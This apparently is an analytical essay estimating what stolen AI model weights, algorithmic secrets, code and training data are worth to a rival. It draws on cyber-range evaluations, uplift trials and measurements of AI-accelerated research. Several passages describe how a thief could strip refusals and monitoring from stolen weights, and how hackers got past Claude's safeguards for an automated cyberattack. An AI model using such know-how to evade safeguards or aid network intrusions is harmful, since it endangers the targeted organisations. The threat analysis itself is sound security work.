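In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Dave Banerjee suggests that another country might pay more than $100 million for a stolen model, but he doubts that the weights have much financial value. If open models are "just a couple months behind the frontier", a stolen model offers only a small improvement and may be hard to sell. The thief also couldn't make money by selling access to the public, because the original developer has more chips and lower costs. The weights alone wouldn't teach a buyer much about how to build the next model.

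Selling access would also be risky. Banerjee points out that a developer can train a model to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. The developer could then enter the phrase into a suspicious service to find out whether it was running the developer's model.

Banerjee calls the post hastily written, and "a couple months" is shorter than the four to eight months that most of the measurements suggest. But even the longer gap doesn't leave a buyer much time. If a government paid $100 million for a model six months ahead of the open ones and needed two months to get it working, it would have four months of advantage, at $25 million a month. Some governments might pay that for a model they could use in a military operation, but it would be expensive for office work.

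A model with a low selling price can still be valuable to the thief. An intelligence agency, for example, might have an urgent use for a model that nobody else would pay much for.

The argument is weakest for unreleased models, because the rival can't buy access to them or distil them, and the open alternatives are further behind. Banerjee makes an exception for unreleased models that would speed up AI research.

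Banerjee imagines a model that makes AI research five times as fast. A rival that kept up that speed for four months would do 20 months of its ordinary research. The fivefold figure is hypothetical, and a rival without enough chips to run many copies of the model wouldn't get the full benefit. But the example shows why a short lead can be worth far more to an AI developer than to someone who only wants to resell the model.

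Banerjee doesn't discuss models that developers offer only to selected customers. A rival outside that group can't simply pay for access, but it may still have a good open-weight alternative. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* relays a WIRED report on tests by the evaluation company Vals, which had models try to break into two simulated corporate networks. A restricted OpenAI model completed about 81 per cent of the objectives, and an open DeepSeek model completed 73 per cent.

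The difference was larger in the harder scenario, where the models had to get through one company's network to reach another's. OpenAI's model completed 27 of the 31 objectives, and DeepSeek's completed 21. An attempt cost $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model and $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's. An attacker with an easier target might therefore do better to make several attempts with the free model than to steal the restricted one.

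## Which capabilities would theft give that the rival could not build?

An attacker who makes repeated attempts with a free model needs that model to succeed at least occasionally. If each attempt has the same chance of success, *p*, and failures don't alert the defenders, then

chance of at least one success in *n* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

An attacker whose model succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts has an 88 per cent chance of getting in within 20 attempts, but if the success rate is zero, more attempts don't help and the attacker needs a better model.

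Money is a poor measure of what the better model is worth to an attacker that could never have trained it. A criminal group with $1 million avoids no training costs by stealing the example model, but it may gain the ability to break into networks it couldn't enter before. An estimate therefore has to describe what the theft would let the group do.

### Comparing two models task by task

The capability gain from theft is the set of tasks that the stolen model completes but the best model the thief already has or can download does not. To find it, an analyst lists the tasks the thief cares about and defines success on each, then runs both models on every task several times with the same tools and token limit. A released model of about the same ability can stand in for the stolen one.

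Suppose the list has 50 tasks. The stolen model completes 35 and the free one 28, with 26 in common. The theft therefore adds nine tasks. The totals differ by only seven because the free model completes two tasks that the stolen one can't. Someone still has to judge the nine individually, since one of them could matter more than the other eight together.

The result also depends on how reliable the model has to be. A hacker can tolerate a model that fails nine times out of ten if nobody notices the failures, but an engineer can't tolerate that failure rate in a model meant to run a power station.

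Tests that are too easy hide how much capability a rival would gain. Epoch AI found that scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks people first used to compare OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The April version of Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), but those benchmarks barely showed it.

### Breaking into company networks

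AISI has published enough results to try this method on hacking. It compared open and closed models on a 32-step simulated network called The Last Ones. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps across its attempts, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

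AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for GPT-5.5 and a newer version of Mythos Preview. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, a network that includes industrial control systems.

Both networks were small and undefended. AISI then spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had solved it. The table's run counts for Zero Energy come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A dash means these sources give no result.

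| Model | The Last Ones | Cooling Tower | Zero Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | – | – |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | Not solved | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | Not solved |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | – | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | – | – | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts are too few to settle small differences. If the first Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 were equally good, Mythos would still get all three successes by chance about one time in ten. Opus 4.6 could also have a true success rate of 20 per cent, since a model with that rate has about a one in nine chance of failing ten times in a row. An attacker using it would then need five attempts on average, which would cost about $425 at the $85 AISI paid for each. In that case, stealing Mythos Preview would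 have saved a few hundred dollars per network of this kind. If Opus 4.6's true rate was zero, the theft would have given the attacker a new ability.

The step counts and the newer version's six successes suggest that the models really did differ. Two equally capable models would produce a six-to-nil result by chance less than one time in a hundred.

The Zero Energy results are much clearer. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, and AISI did not deliberately build a route through it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models started without login details and had to recover the research section's chief administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI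 had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models always succeeded, so the test can now distinguish them only by time and cost.

A rival would probably have gained this ability by stealing Astra in September 2026, when OpenAI began releasing it. AISI has so far reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so we have to infer how an open-weight model would do. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and Kimi K3, the summer's strongest open model, was well behind the leading American models at hacking. The Decoder reports that the American models averaged 76.2 per cent on a test of writing exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser, and that K3 could not complete the hardest levels.

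If open models keep trailing by the four to seven months that AISI measured earlier, an open model of Astra's class would appear between January and April 2027, and the stolen ability would no longer be exclusive. That model could take longer to appear, because Astra's result was another large jump.

A second developer can also reach the same level without theft. GPT-5.5 followed Mythos Preview within weeks, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI regards hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of general gains in programming and autonomy. A rival that makes good progress on general models can therefore expect to gain some of this ability anyway.

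### From a simulated network to a real one

A thief would need more than the model to attack a well-defended company. Zero Energy, the simulated company, had automatic protection on its machines but no security staff or AI system to respond to the attack. AISI had switched off one of Windows' defences because it didn't work well with the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into.

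Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that the results don't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. AISI expects that better software around the model, a bigger token budget or human guidance could improve the results.

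These limits matter more for predicting real attacks than for comparing models. As long as Sol and the Astra models faced the same network, the router mistake can't explain why only the Astra models got through.

How much a thief gains also depends on who works for it. If it already employs skilled hackers, its gain is the difference the stolen model makes to their work. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. A major intelligence agency has people who can complete an attack like The Last Ones in 20 hours, so at an assumed $100 an hour, replacing the model with their labour would cost $2,000. For 1,000 such networks, the agency could save up to $2 million and about 11 years of one person's work, less the cost of running the model. The agency would be able to carry out more of these attacks, and faster, while a small criminal group without experts might become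 able to carry them out for the first time.

### Using the model without its safeguards

AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off, so the results are closer to what a thief could do with the models than to what a customer could. A thief can train out a model's refusals and run it without the separate programs that screen requests and answers.

The difference is large for Astra. Axios reported in September 2026 that OpenAI would limit access to the model's most powerful cyber functions, and OpenAI reserved them for a small group of testers. An ordinary subscriber who asks Astra to break into a network should get a refusal, but someone with the weights could use the ability AISI measured. Paying for the public version is therefore a poor alternative to theft for this purpose, even though both give access to the same underlying model.

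Attackers can sometimes get past safeguards without stealing the model. The Cipher Brief mentions Anthropic's announcement that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude for a largely automated cyberattack. But a developer can watch for such attacks on its own service and warn the victims, which it can't do for a stolen copy.

Removing a stolen model's safeguards adds little if the thief already has an equally capable model without them. According to The Decoder, the open model Kimi K3 helped with exploit development and offensive operations without refusing. So the gain comes from tasks that open models can't do and that the developer's safeguards would have blocked.

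Stealing the weights removes the developer's safeguards and monitoring, but an attacker would still have to gain a first foothold in the target and avoid or outpace its defenders. Mathur quotes AISI naming all of these as barriers.

### Does a model help people in a laboratory?

A model's biology capabilities are harder to measure than its hacking capabilities because a person has to carry out the lab work. A model may answer every exam question correctly and still be of little help to someone whose cell cultures keep dying. Researchers usually measure this help by giving one group an AI model and another group only ordinary internet access, then comparing how they do. The difference is called uplift.

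Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of this kind in February 2026. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI and some without. About 5 per cent of the group with AI (four people) completed the core sequence, compared with about 7 per cent of the group without it (five people), so the trial found no sign that AI helped novices finish. When Hong and colleagues pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62.

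That range runs from a moderate handicap to more than a doubling. The trial rules out very large average benefits from mid-2025 models for people like these, but much stronger models have come out since. A trained biologist might also gain more or less than a novice.

Even a precise result would not measure the value of a theft, because the comparison group had no AI, whereas a thief could have used an open-weight model. The advantage of a stolen model over an open-weight one is likely to be smaller, and so harder to detect. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in success from 20 to 25 per cent, for example, a trial would need more than a thousand people in each group.

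### A stolen AI researcher

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a model able to do the work of AI researchers would be far more valuable to steal than any other. If China stole one, it could use it to build a better model, which could then build the next, and so on, in what he called an intelligence explosion. China could do this even if it had previously been far behind, and "any lead the US had would vanish". He thought the theft of GPT-4's weights, by contrast, would do little for China without the methods used to make the model.

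In this argument, a stolen model is a means of production, so the gain could last after newer models overtake it. That would happen only if the model sped up research substantially and the thief had enough chips to run it and act on its ideas. Aschenbrenner expected China to be able to build data centres faster than the United States, partly because it can add electricity more easily. In late 2026, though, Chinese developers were short of advanced chips, and extra electricity doesn't make up for that shortage.

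The simplest estimate of the time gained is

extra months = (speed-up − 1) × months of use

A rival that uses stolen models to do research at 1.5 times its normal pace for six months makes nine months of progress, a gain of three months. If the rival's own models already speed up its research by a factor of 1.2, the theft adds only (1.5 − 1.2) × 6 = 1.8 months. These calculations and the ones that follow are illustrative.

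The leader is also using the same model, or a newer one. If it works at twice its old pace for six months, it makes 12 months of progress. The rival makes nine months of progress with the theft, compared with six without it. A theft can therefore gain the rival three months even though the leader's advantage grows by three months instead of six.

### Why faster work isn't equally faster progress

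A research team spends part of its time writing code and analysing results, which AI can speed up, and part of its time waiting for experiments to run. If *w* is the share of time spent waiting and AI makes everything else *k* times as fast, then

research speed-up = 1 ÷ (*w* + (1 − *w*) ÷ *k*)

If half of research time is spent waiting, doing the rest of the work four times as fast makes research only 1.6 times as fast overall. Even if the rest took no time, research would be only twice as fast. The table gives the months gained over a six-month period.

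| Share of time waiting for experiments | Other work 2 times as fast | 4 times as fast | 12 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.6 months | 7.7 months | 13.2 months |
| 50% | 2.0 months | 3.6 months | 5.1 months |
| 75% | 0.9 months | 1.4 months | 1.8 months |

A rival with few chips spends more of its time waiting, so it belongs nearer the bottom of the table. It also can't run experiments on chips that are already running copies of the stolen model.

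Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied similar reasoning to Anthropic's figures on how much code its staff produce. If work other than coding is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise output only up to a limit. He notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. They may have good reason to, because the share of time spent waiting isn't fixed. Researchers with more help can plan experiments more carefully, stop bad ones early, or get the same information from smaller ones.

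### How much has AI sped up research at Anthropic?

In September 2026, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The figure comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. It also measures the share of work rather than the speed-up. If that 26 per cent took no time and everything else went at the old pace, research would go 1.35 times as fast.

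A more direct measurement came in November, after METR had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

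The estimate depends on choices that METR could have made differently. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Outsiders can't examine much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

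METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. If we apply that to the 1.9 figure, AI alone speeds up research by a factor of about 1.7, and a thief who achieved the same effect for six months would gain about 4.3 months of research progress. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up nearer 1.3 or 3, which would put the gain between 1.4 and 9.6 months.

Employees gave much higher figures in informal polls, saying the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR regarded these polls as very weak evidence and pointed out that making individuals faster doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor. If half the time is spent waiting and the rest of the work becomes 12 times as fast, the formula above gives an overall speed-up of 1.85. That is close to METR's measurement, but the half is invented, so the match may be a coincidence.

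A thief would also have to take the right model. The Indian Express reports that unreleased internal models were behind the gains, and that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that, judging by public models alone, one could argue that the pace of progress had hardly changed apart from a single jump at Mythos. A rival that stole a released model might gain a good programming assistant but miss most of the research speed-up.

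Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises it as overall progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had not found a sustained doubling. But on 10 November it declared in a regulatory filing that it had met the threshold, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026).

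Anthropic based that decision on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it said this judgment was uncertain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that earlier models, from mid-July, had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

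Anthropic's staff told METR that people still do most of the research, with help from AI, although there were signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. A thief in late 2026 would therefore get a very good research assistant, but would still need human researchers because the AI would not yet be the automated researcher in Aschenbrenner's argument.

### When the gain compounds

Suppose a rival works at 1.5 times its normal pace for six months and uses the extra progress to build a model that raises its pace to 2.25 times normal for the next six. It makes 22.5 months of progress in a year, 10.5 months more than normal. If its pace stays at 1.5 times normal, it gains six months. The gains keep growing only if each new model speeds up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down.

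Cotra argues that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a "naive extrapolation" implies superintelligence within a year. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks large enough to stop further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that finding. Both were assessing a company with enormous computing power.

To get the second round of gains in the example, the rival has to train a better model. A rival that stole the weights because it couldn't afford a $0.7 billion run probably can't pay for the next run either. It could train the stolen model further, which costs less, but the gains would then depend on how much that model can still improve. Compounding therefore helps most when a rival already has many chips and is behind mainly in its models.

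Restrictions on the leader could make theft more valuable. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait between training a more capable model and using it to improve later ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. A thief wouldn't have to observe either wait. If it copied a model on the day training finished and took two months to get it working, it would start using the model for research a month before an owner bound by a 90-day wait.

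## What are stolen algorithms, code and data worth?

Stolen weights give a rival one model that it can use immediately, but they reveal only part of what it needs to know to train a successor. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that stolen know-how is valuable in a different way. An algorithmic insight gives the rival a "generative advantage", because it can use the insight in every model it trains afterwards.

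One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. A rival that had learned the method before its inventors published it could have made each of its later language models much more useful, though it would not have had a new model to run right away.

A thief without the chips, data and engineers to use an insight could still sell it to someone who has them.

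### What makes an insight valuable

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort insights by the stage at which they help. The examples come from their appendix.

| Stage | Examples | What the insight mainly saves |
|---|---|---|
| Before and during training | The Transformer, the design behind most current language models; rules for dividing compute between a bigger model and more data | Training compute |
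| After the main training | RLHF; low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a model through a small set of extra numbers | The cost of retraining the whole model |
| Running the model | Speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a large one checks it | Inference compute |

All of these are public, so stealing them today would be worth nothing. An insight is worth more if it is still secret and likely to have a long shelf life, which is the time until the rival finds it independently or something better replaces it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think shelf life can be anything from weeks to years.

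A rival that had stolen the rule OpenAI researchers published in January 2020 for dividing compute between model size and training data would have copied a mistake. DeepMind researchers published a better rule, known as Chinchilla, in March 2022. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that later researchers traced the error partly to the small models in the original experiments. It estimates that at 2023 levels of compute, switching to Chinchilla cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.7.

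Value also depends on how easily an insight transfers to other models, chips and tasks. FlashAttention, for example, rearranges part of a model's calculation so that the chip moves less data in and out of memory. The idea could help on many kinds of chip, but code written for Nvidia's chips may need a lot of rewriting to run on another company's.

### Pricing an insight by the compute it replaces

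A simple way to price an insight is to ask how much extra compute the rival would have to buy to get the same results without it:

value = (compute multiplier − 1) × rival's yearly training spend × shelf life in years

Suppose a rival spends $2 billion a year on training and steals an insight that cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three. Its $2 billion now buys results that would otherwise cost $6 billion, a difference of $4 billion a year. If the insight stays useful for eight months, it is worth about $2.7 billion. This calculation and the others in this section are illustrative.

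But the rival may never have planned to spend $6 billion. If it only wants the results it would have got anyway, it can cut its training budget to a third:

money saved = (1 − 1 ÷ compute multiplier) × yearly training spend × shelf life in years

The insight can save the rival at most about $0.9 billion in cash. The remaining $1.8 billion is the value of the added capability, measured by what the extra compute would have cost.

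The two measures differ most for large multipliers. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei as saying that leading companies frequently find multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes about 2, and occasionally about 10. The table applies both formulas to the same rival.

| Multiplier | Extra compute the insight replaces | Most the rival could save |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | $0.27 billion | $0.22 billion |
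| 2 | $1.33 billion | $0.67 billion |
| 3 | $2.67 billion | $0.89 billion |
| 10 | $12 billion | $1.2 billion |

The result also depends on which spending the insight affects. Applied to all of MiniMax's R&D compute, reportedly $141 million a year, the threefold insight is worth $188 million. If it helps only with the final training runs and not with experiments, it is worth about $42 million.

The formula also gives a value near zero for a small group that hardly trains models. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that such a group could use stolen post-training methods to strengthen a public model cheaply. The gain is in the tasks the improved model can do.

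### Overlapping and familiar insights

A new technique often fixes a problem that an older one has already partly fixed, so multiplying their separate gains overstates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues measured several improvements one at a time on small models, and the gains multiplied to 21.7x. When they combined the improvements, the gain was only 7.9x.

In their data, the combined gain is roughly the product of the individual gains, raised to the power of 0.67. If a threefold insight shrank in the same way when the rival added it to its existing methods, it would become a 2.1-fold gain, and its value would fall from $2.7 billion to about $1.5 billion. This adjustment is rough, because other techniques could overlap more or less.

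The rival may also have its own method for solving the same problem. If that method already cuts compute by a factor of two and the stolen one replaces it, the theft improves efficiency by a factor of only 1.5. That is worth $0.67 billion over eight months, or $0.5 billion if the rival needs the first two months to start using the stolen method. If the rival already knows the technique, the theft is worth nothing. Outsiders rarely know what methods a rival has, so accounting for them may be the hardest part of the estimate.

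### Do the gains carry over to other scales?

An insight that triples efficiency on a small model may do more or less for a large one. Gundlach and colleagues trained small Transformers and compared them with LSTMs, an older design. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach modest accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to the compute used in 2017 gives a factor of about 77. But a set of later refinements to the Transformer helped about equally at every size they tried, and most individual changes they tested cut compute by less than a factor of two.

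If the biggest gains grow with scale, they go mainly to developers with many chips. A rival with little compute would get a smaller multiplier from the same secret and apply it to a smaller budget. This weakens Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' argument that stolen insights can help a rival overcome a shortage of chips.

However, the evidence comes from very small models, with at most 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the projections run about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. The projections have also changed between versions. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the 2017 factor as 91, and an earlier abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* put the total efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023 at 6,930-fold, while the current version puts it at 3,360-fold.

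People also disagree about whether finding a major insight takes a lot of compute. Epoch AI argued that the biggest advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. A critic on the LessWrong page for *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* replied that researchers first developed the three largest advances at tiny scale. If Epoch AI is right, a rival with few chips is unlikely to find such an insight by itself, so a stolen one would stay valuable for a long time. If the critic is right, the rival might find it fairly soon with small experiments.

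*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) instead compared 809 finished models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It separated the effects of compute, release date and developer on their scores. Microsoft got about 61 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much. But compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models.

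These company advantages seemed larger among developers of small models, although the pattern was not statistically significant. Gundlach and colleagues' apparently opposite finding concerns published designs, while a company's advantage in this study also includes its data, its fine-tuning and any larger models it used as teachers. A rival with few chips might therefore gain more from a recipe for small, efficient models than from a new design that helps only at very large scale.

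In the regression, a multiplier that triples effective compute raises an MMLU-Pro score of 50 per cent to about 59, and a tenfold multiplier raises it to about 69. These figures don't cover reasoning models, and the regression uses outside estimates of compute for many of the closed models.

### Are American secrets worth 10 to 100 times the compute?

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner claimed that American companies' algorithmic secrets "could easily be worth 10x-100x compute". He assumed that the companies would be years ahead and would manage to keep their secrets. He also assumed that efficiency improves by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. If a rival learned nothing in the meantime, the leader's advantage would be

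multiplier = (yearly efficiency gain)^(lead in years)

The last column of the table uses Epoch AI's best guess for all improvements in algorithms and data, which is tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 times.

| Lead in methods | At Aschenbrenner's rate | At tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 1 year | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2 years | 10 | 100 |
| 4 years | 100 | 10,000 |

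At his own rate, a lead would have to be two years long to reach the bottom of his range. Chinese models were about six months behind in late 2026, so at that rate the secrets would be worth a factor of about two. Even at the top of Epoch AI's range, six months is worth only a factor of seven.

The most valuable secret since his essay was probably how to train reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to these models was worth a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though they cost more to run. OpenAI announced the first, o1, in September 2024. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and published its method. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, although the figure for o1 is speculative. It also relays a rumour that Anthropic reproduced o1's method within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

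For a rival spending $2 billion a year, an insight that makes compute ten times as effective for four months is equivalent to $6 billion of extra compute, but it saves at most $0.6 billion of the rival's actual spending. A thief could have gained more by stealing the method before OpenAI announced o1, since OpenAI had probably finished the model some time earlier.

Within seven months, scientists outside DeepMind also came close to matching AlphaFold 2, the company's program for predicting protein shapes, though they knew only the outlines of its design. Their version scored about 80 on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2, and may have used half as much compute.

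Mertens and colleagues' coefficients imply that OpenAI used compute 4.6 times as efficiently as DeepSeek and 1.5 times as efficiently as Qwen, Alibaba's AI group. If we use only the larger models from major developers, the factors are 4.2 for DeepSeek and 24 for Qwen. The estimate for OpenAI is too imprecise to rule out a factor of 10, but these numbers don't give much support to a factor of 100.

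None of this fully refutes Aschenbrenner. He also predicted that poor security would leak key methods to China within 12 to 24 months, so a narrow gap could mean that the secrets were valuable and leaked. The known cases of fast copying are a biased sample, too. Anyone using o1 could see that it reasoned before answering, but a training trick that leaves no visible trace could stay secret for years. Still, for a rival six months behind, I would use a factor of between two and five for all of the leader's secrets combined, and 10x only for a rare breakthrough whose advantage would be brief.

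### Ten kilobytes a month

Dean measured secrets by size in his forecast for AI 2027. He imagined ranking a company's information from the past month by usefulness and taking the top 10 kilobytes of text or code. He counted the company's defences as having failed if more than 1 kilobyte of this (about 170 words of English) leaked.

He estimated that around 1,000 employees of a leading American company had broad access to such secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory. He also thought a $5,000 bribe to an office cleaner might be enough to get some. He gives sizes of 1 kilobyte for the secrets and 2 terabytes for the weights, which differ by a factor of two billion, although he says stealing the secrets takes about a million times less bandwidth.

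The measure helps a company judge its security, but not what the 10 kilobytes are worth. For a rough estimate, we can assume they contain everything behind one month of efficiency gains. If efficiency triples each year, it improves by a factor of 1.1 in a month, which is worth about $0.13 billion to the rival with a $2 billion budget. A spy who passed on every month's secrets for a year would deliver the whole threefold gain.

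A single month's secrets could be worth much more or much less, because progress is uneven and one sentence might contain most of the value. Dean's measure also leaves out older secrets, which a rival six months behind may want.

### Code

Little public evidence exists on what a leading company's training software costs to write and test, but we can estimate the labour it would save a rival. Epoch AI puts junior researchers' pay at about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. If it takes 50 junior researchers a year to write and test the software, their pay would total about $17.5 million at the American companies' salaries and $5 million to $10 million at DeepSeek's. The lower range is the right one for a Chinese rival, because that is what it would have to pay to develop the software itself.

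The code may be worth far more if it keeps chips busier. Raising utilisation from 30 to 40 per cent gives a third more training from the same chips. For the rival spending $2 billion a year, the extra training over eight months would otherwise require $0.44 billion of compute.

Studies that count only FLOP don't measure this gain. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of FlashAttention, which saves time without changing the FLOP count. They also note that methods of spreading a model across many chips make large training runs more feasible. The rival benefits less if it uses different chips or already has good software.

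### Training data and practice tasks

A stolen dataset is worth only its advantage over the data the rival could download or buy. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the gains from better data with the gains from better models between 2019 and 2025. Their oldest dataset, OpenWebText, held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. The newest ones draw on scrapes of the whole internet, from which trained filters select the text most likely to improve a model. Data accounted for most of the gain, although they call it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered much less.

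The datasets that Gundlach and colleagues describe are public, so a rival doesn't need to steal them. They cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency, and the creators of a newer public dataset claimed a tenfold gain. A private collection of web text is worth stealing only if it is better than the best public ones.

Data that a company commissions or generates is harder to replace. Epoch AI reports that Surge AI, which sells training data, had more than $1 billion in revenue, and that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Part of that spending goes to reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks and automatic graders a model uses to learn by trial and error. A rival that steals these environments doesn't have to pay experts and programmers to build them, but still has to pay for the training.

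Suppose a rival steals environments that cost $500 million to build. If half duplicate tasks it already has, and it could have bought another quarter for half the original price, the theft saves it about $190 million. This counts the remaining quarter at its full original cost, though it may have no local price because few companies in China sell such tasks.

Environments also become less useful as models improve, because a model learns little from a task it always solves. They may stay useful for longer to a rival that is behind, since tasks the leader's model always solves can still be difficult for the rival's.

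### Records of failed experiments

A record of what didn't work lets a rival skip the same dead ends. The possible saving is large because most R&D compute goes to experiments, even at companies behind the frontier. The saving is roughly

experiment spending × share of experiments the records rule out × shelf life in years

A rival that spends $1.8 billion a year on experiments and can skip a fifth of them for eight months saves $240 million. On the same terms, MiniMax, which uses about $109 million of R&D compute a year outside its final training runs, would save about $15 million. The one-fifth figure is an assumption, since no public study measures how many experiments a rival could skip.

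Mertens and colleagues found large differences in compute efficiency even between models from the same company. After they allowed for compute, release date and developer, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. Some models were built for specialised purposes, which may explain part of the gap, but its size suggests that even experienced developers often can't predict which recipe will work well. Records of expensive failures could therefore be especially useful to a rival that can't afford to repeat them.

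Failed experiments can also mislead. Researchers long thought that SGD, a simple method for adjusting a model's weights, was inherently worse for Transformers than the more complicated Adam. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that found only a small difference once the settings were right, although they had trouble scaling SGD in their own experiments. They also warn that a technique could do badly on small models and well on large ones. A rival would therefore need to know the scale and settings of each failed experiment before ruling out the idea.

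## How much computing does it take to use stolen weights?

A thief that has copied a model's weights can skip the training but still needs chips to run the model. The chips need enough memory to hold the weights and must produce tokens fast enough for the thief's intended work. The calculations here that use the example model are illustrative.

### Holding the model in memory

An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the example model's 2-terabyte file needs at least 2,000 ÷ 80 = 25 chips.

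That leaves no memory for the intermediate results (the KV cache) that a model stores for every token as it reads a text, to avoid recalculating them for each new word. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) puts the cache at about 0.28 gigabytes for 8,500 tokens with Kimi K2.6. H100s usually come in servers of eight, and four servers would hold the example model with 560 gigabytes to spare. Those 32 chips cost about $0.56 million a year at $2 per chip-hour.

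A thief needs fewer chips if each has more memory. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, so 15 of them can hold the file. The thief can also shrink the file by storing the weights less precisely. If each weight takes up one byte, cutting that to half a byte reduces the file to 1 terabyte, which fits on 13 H100s. The model may make more mistakes as a result.

### Producing tokens

For each token, every active parameter takes one multiplication and one addition, so

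tokens per second per chip = useful FLOP per second ÷ (2 × active parameters)

The example model uses 400 billion parameters per token, which takes 8×10^11 FLOP. If a chip does 10^14 useful FLOP per second, a tenth of an H100's peak, it produces 125 tokens a second.

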